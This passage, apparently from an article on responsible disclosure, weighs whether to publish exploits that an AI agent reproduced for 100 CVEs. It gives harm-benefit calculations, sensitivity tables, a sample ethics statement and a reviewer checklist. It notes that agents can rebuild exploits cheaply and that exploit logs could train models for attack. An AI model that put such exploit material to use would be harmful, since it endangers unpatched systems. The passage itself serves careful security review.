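| No public exploit, few exposed systems | 200 | 0.5 points | $5,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| No public exploit, many exposed systems | 5,000 | 2 points | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $8,000 |

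The third exploit should clearly stay private. Publishing it would lead to about 100 extra attacks (2% of 5,000), and no plausible change to the figures would reverse the decision. The first two look worth publishing, but only by a small margin.

### When the decision changes

For the flaw with few exposed systems, the team writes down a low and a high value for each uncertain input. The last column shows the value of each input at which publishing stops being worthwhile if the other two keep their expected values.

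| Input | Low | Expected | High | Withhold above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | 100 | 200 | 600 | 320 |
| Increase in chance of attack | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 2 points | 0.8 points |
| Loss per attack | $1,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 |

Any one of the high values is enough to reverse the decision. The added harm is $100 with all the low values and $600,000 with all the high ones. A statement that gives only the expected figure of $5,000 would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

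A team can also misjudge the expected harm by using only the most likely value. Suppose the team thinks there is a 75% chance that publication adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of attack, and a 25% chance that it adds 2. The average is 0.875 percentage points, so the expected harm is $8,750. That is more than the benefit, even though publishing would probably do more good than harm.

Sorting errors are a bigger danger. If the team underestimates how widely people use one of the 27 programs, and its flaw belongs with the widely exposed ones, publishing the exploit adds $2 million of expected harm. The other 26 exploits together bring a net gain of only $78,000. Publishing an exploit for one of the 27 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such an error is below about one in 665, and download counts and internet scans can't give that much confidence.

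The benefit is uncertain too. If the 40 other teams could each have an AI agent rebuild the exploit for about $5, as CVE-Genie's costs suggest, they would save only $200 in total. Attackers could rebuild it just as cheaply, so the added harm would also fall, but it would have to fall by 96% to match. The team should therefore withhold these 27 exploits, publish the environments and verifiers, and review the figures again in six months.

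The 48 exploits in the first group are safer to publish if the existing public exploits are as effective as the team's. Suppose a public exploit only crashes the program, while the team's version takes control of it. Publication might then add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of attack, and the added harm would be $25,000, well above the benefit of $8,000. On these figures, the team needs to be about 92% sure that the public exploit is equally effective. It can check this by running the public exploit in a disposable virtual machine.

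Releasing an environment needs a separate estimate. Setting up old software takes much longer than writing a simple exploit, so a ready-made environment might save each of the 40 teams ten hours, or $40,000 in total. If 5,000 systems are exposed and each attack causes a $20,000 loss, publishing the environment is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer than two extra attacks. The publishing team can check this beforehand by running an open-weight agent with and without the environment.

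### What the calculation leaves out

In this calculation, a dollar lost by a clinic counts the same as a dollar saved by a well-funded laboratory. A release can therefore pass even if the people who lose are much poorer than those who gain. The team should record who is likely to lose as well as how much.

Some people would object to weighing harms against benefits. When Hantke and colleagues interviewed security researchers about the purpose of ethics review, some spoke of minimising harm and weighing it against benefits, while others spoke only of avoiding harm. The second group may take harm to mean violating someone's rights. If so, larger benefits don't justify it, and the team needs to explain why publishing doesn't violate the rights of people who patch late.

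The formula also multiplies averages, which works badly for self-spreading attacks such as WannaCry. A small chance of a very large loss may account for most of their expected harm, so the team should withhold such exploits regardless of the average.

Published logs can cause harm that isn't tied to any of the 100 flaws. If someone trains a model on the logs and it gets better at exploiting other software, the team has no obvious count of exposed systems to use in estimating the harm. It can still report the result of a fine-tuning test.

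The calculation also leaves out the extra work for maintainers and any effect on how soon people update. Because the authors choose the inputs and gain a publication, they should show the figures to someone who gains nothing from the paper.

The team could put the result in its ethics statement like this:

> We reproduced 100 CVEs. For 84 of them, a fix has been in the main distributions for more than 90 days, and our dataset gives the fixed version and date for each. We publish 48 exploits, all for flaws with an existing public exploit that we ran and found equally effective. We withhold the other 36 because a small error in our estimate of exposed systems would make publication harmful, and reviewers can inspect them privately. Another 12 flaws have recent fixes, and we will reconsider them after 90 days. The last four have no fix that users can install, so we withhold everything about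 them and have contacted the maintainers. Clinics and small organisations that cannot update gain little from this release, so we include workarounds where we know them. Training an open-weight model on our logs could help attackers, so we publish only a small sample.

This is shorter than CVE-Genie's full statement, and readers can check most of it. If the dataset lists 60 public exploits, or a fix dated last month, they will know something is wrong.

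### A checklist for reviewers

Reviewers can ask authors about doubts the text doesn't settle. Hantke and colleagues explain that at conferences with an ethics committee, one or two members read each flagged paper and can send the authors questions through the submission system. ACM CCS, where Ullah and colleagues published the CVE-Genie paper, has relied on the chairs of its subject tracks instead of a central committee, so more depends on ordinary reviewers noticing a problem. A request for a date, a count or a file is easier to answer and harder to evade than a request for more discussion of ethics.

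- Which version fixed each flaw, when did it come out, and does the exploit fail on it?
- Do the selection criteria and the dataset match what the authors claim in the ethics statement?
- How many exploits did someone review, how many did the team withhold, and why?
- Is there already a public exploit for each flaw, and did the authors run it to see whether it is as good as theirs?
- Who will still be running the vulnerable software on the day of release, and does the package contain anything that helps them?
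- Did the team search the logs for exploits, passwords and unreported flaws before putting them online?
- Which model produced the logs, and how much would they help someone train another one?
- Which uncertain figure would change the decision to publish, and how far would it have to move?
- Could the authors support the paper's claims with a smaller release?
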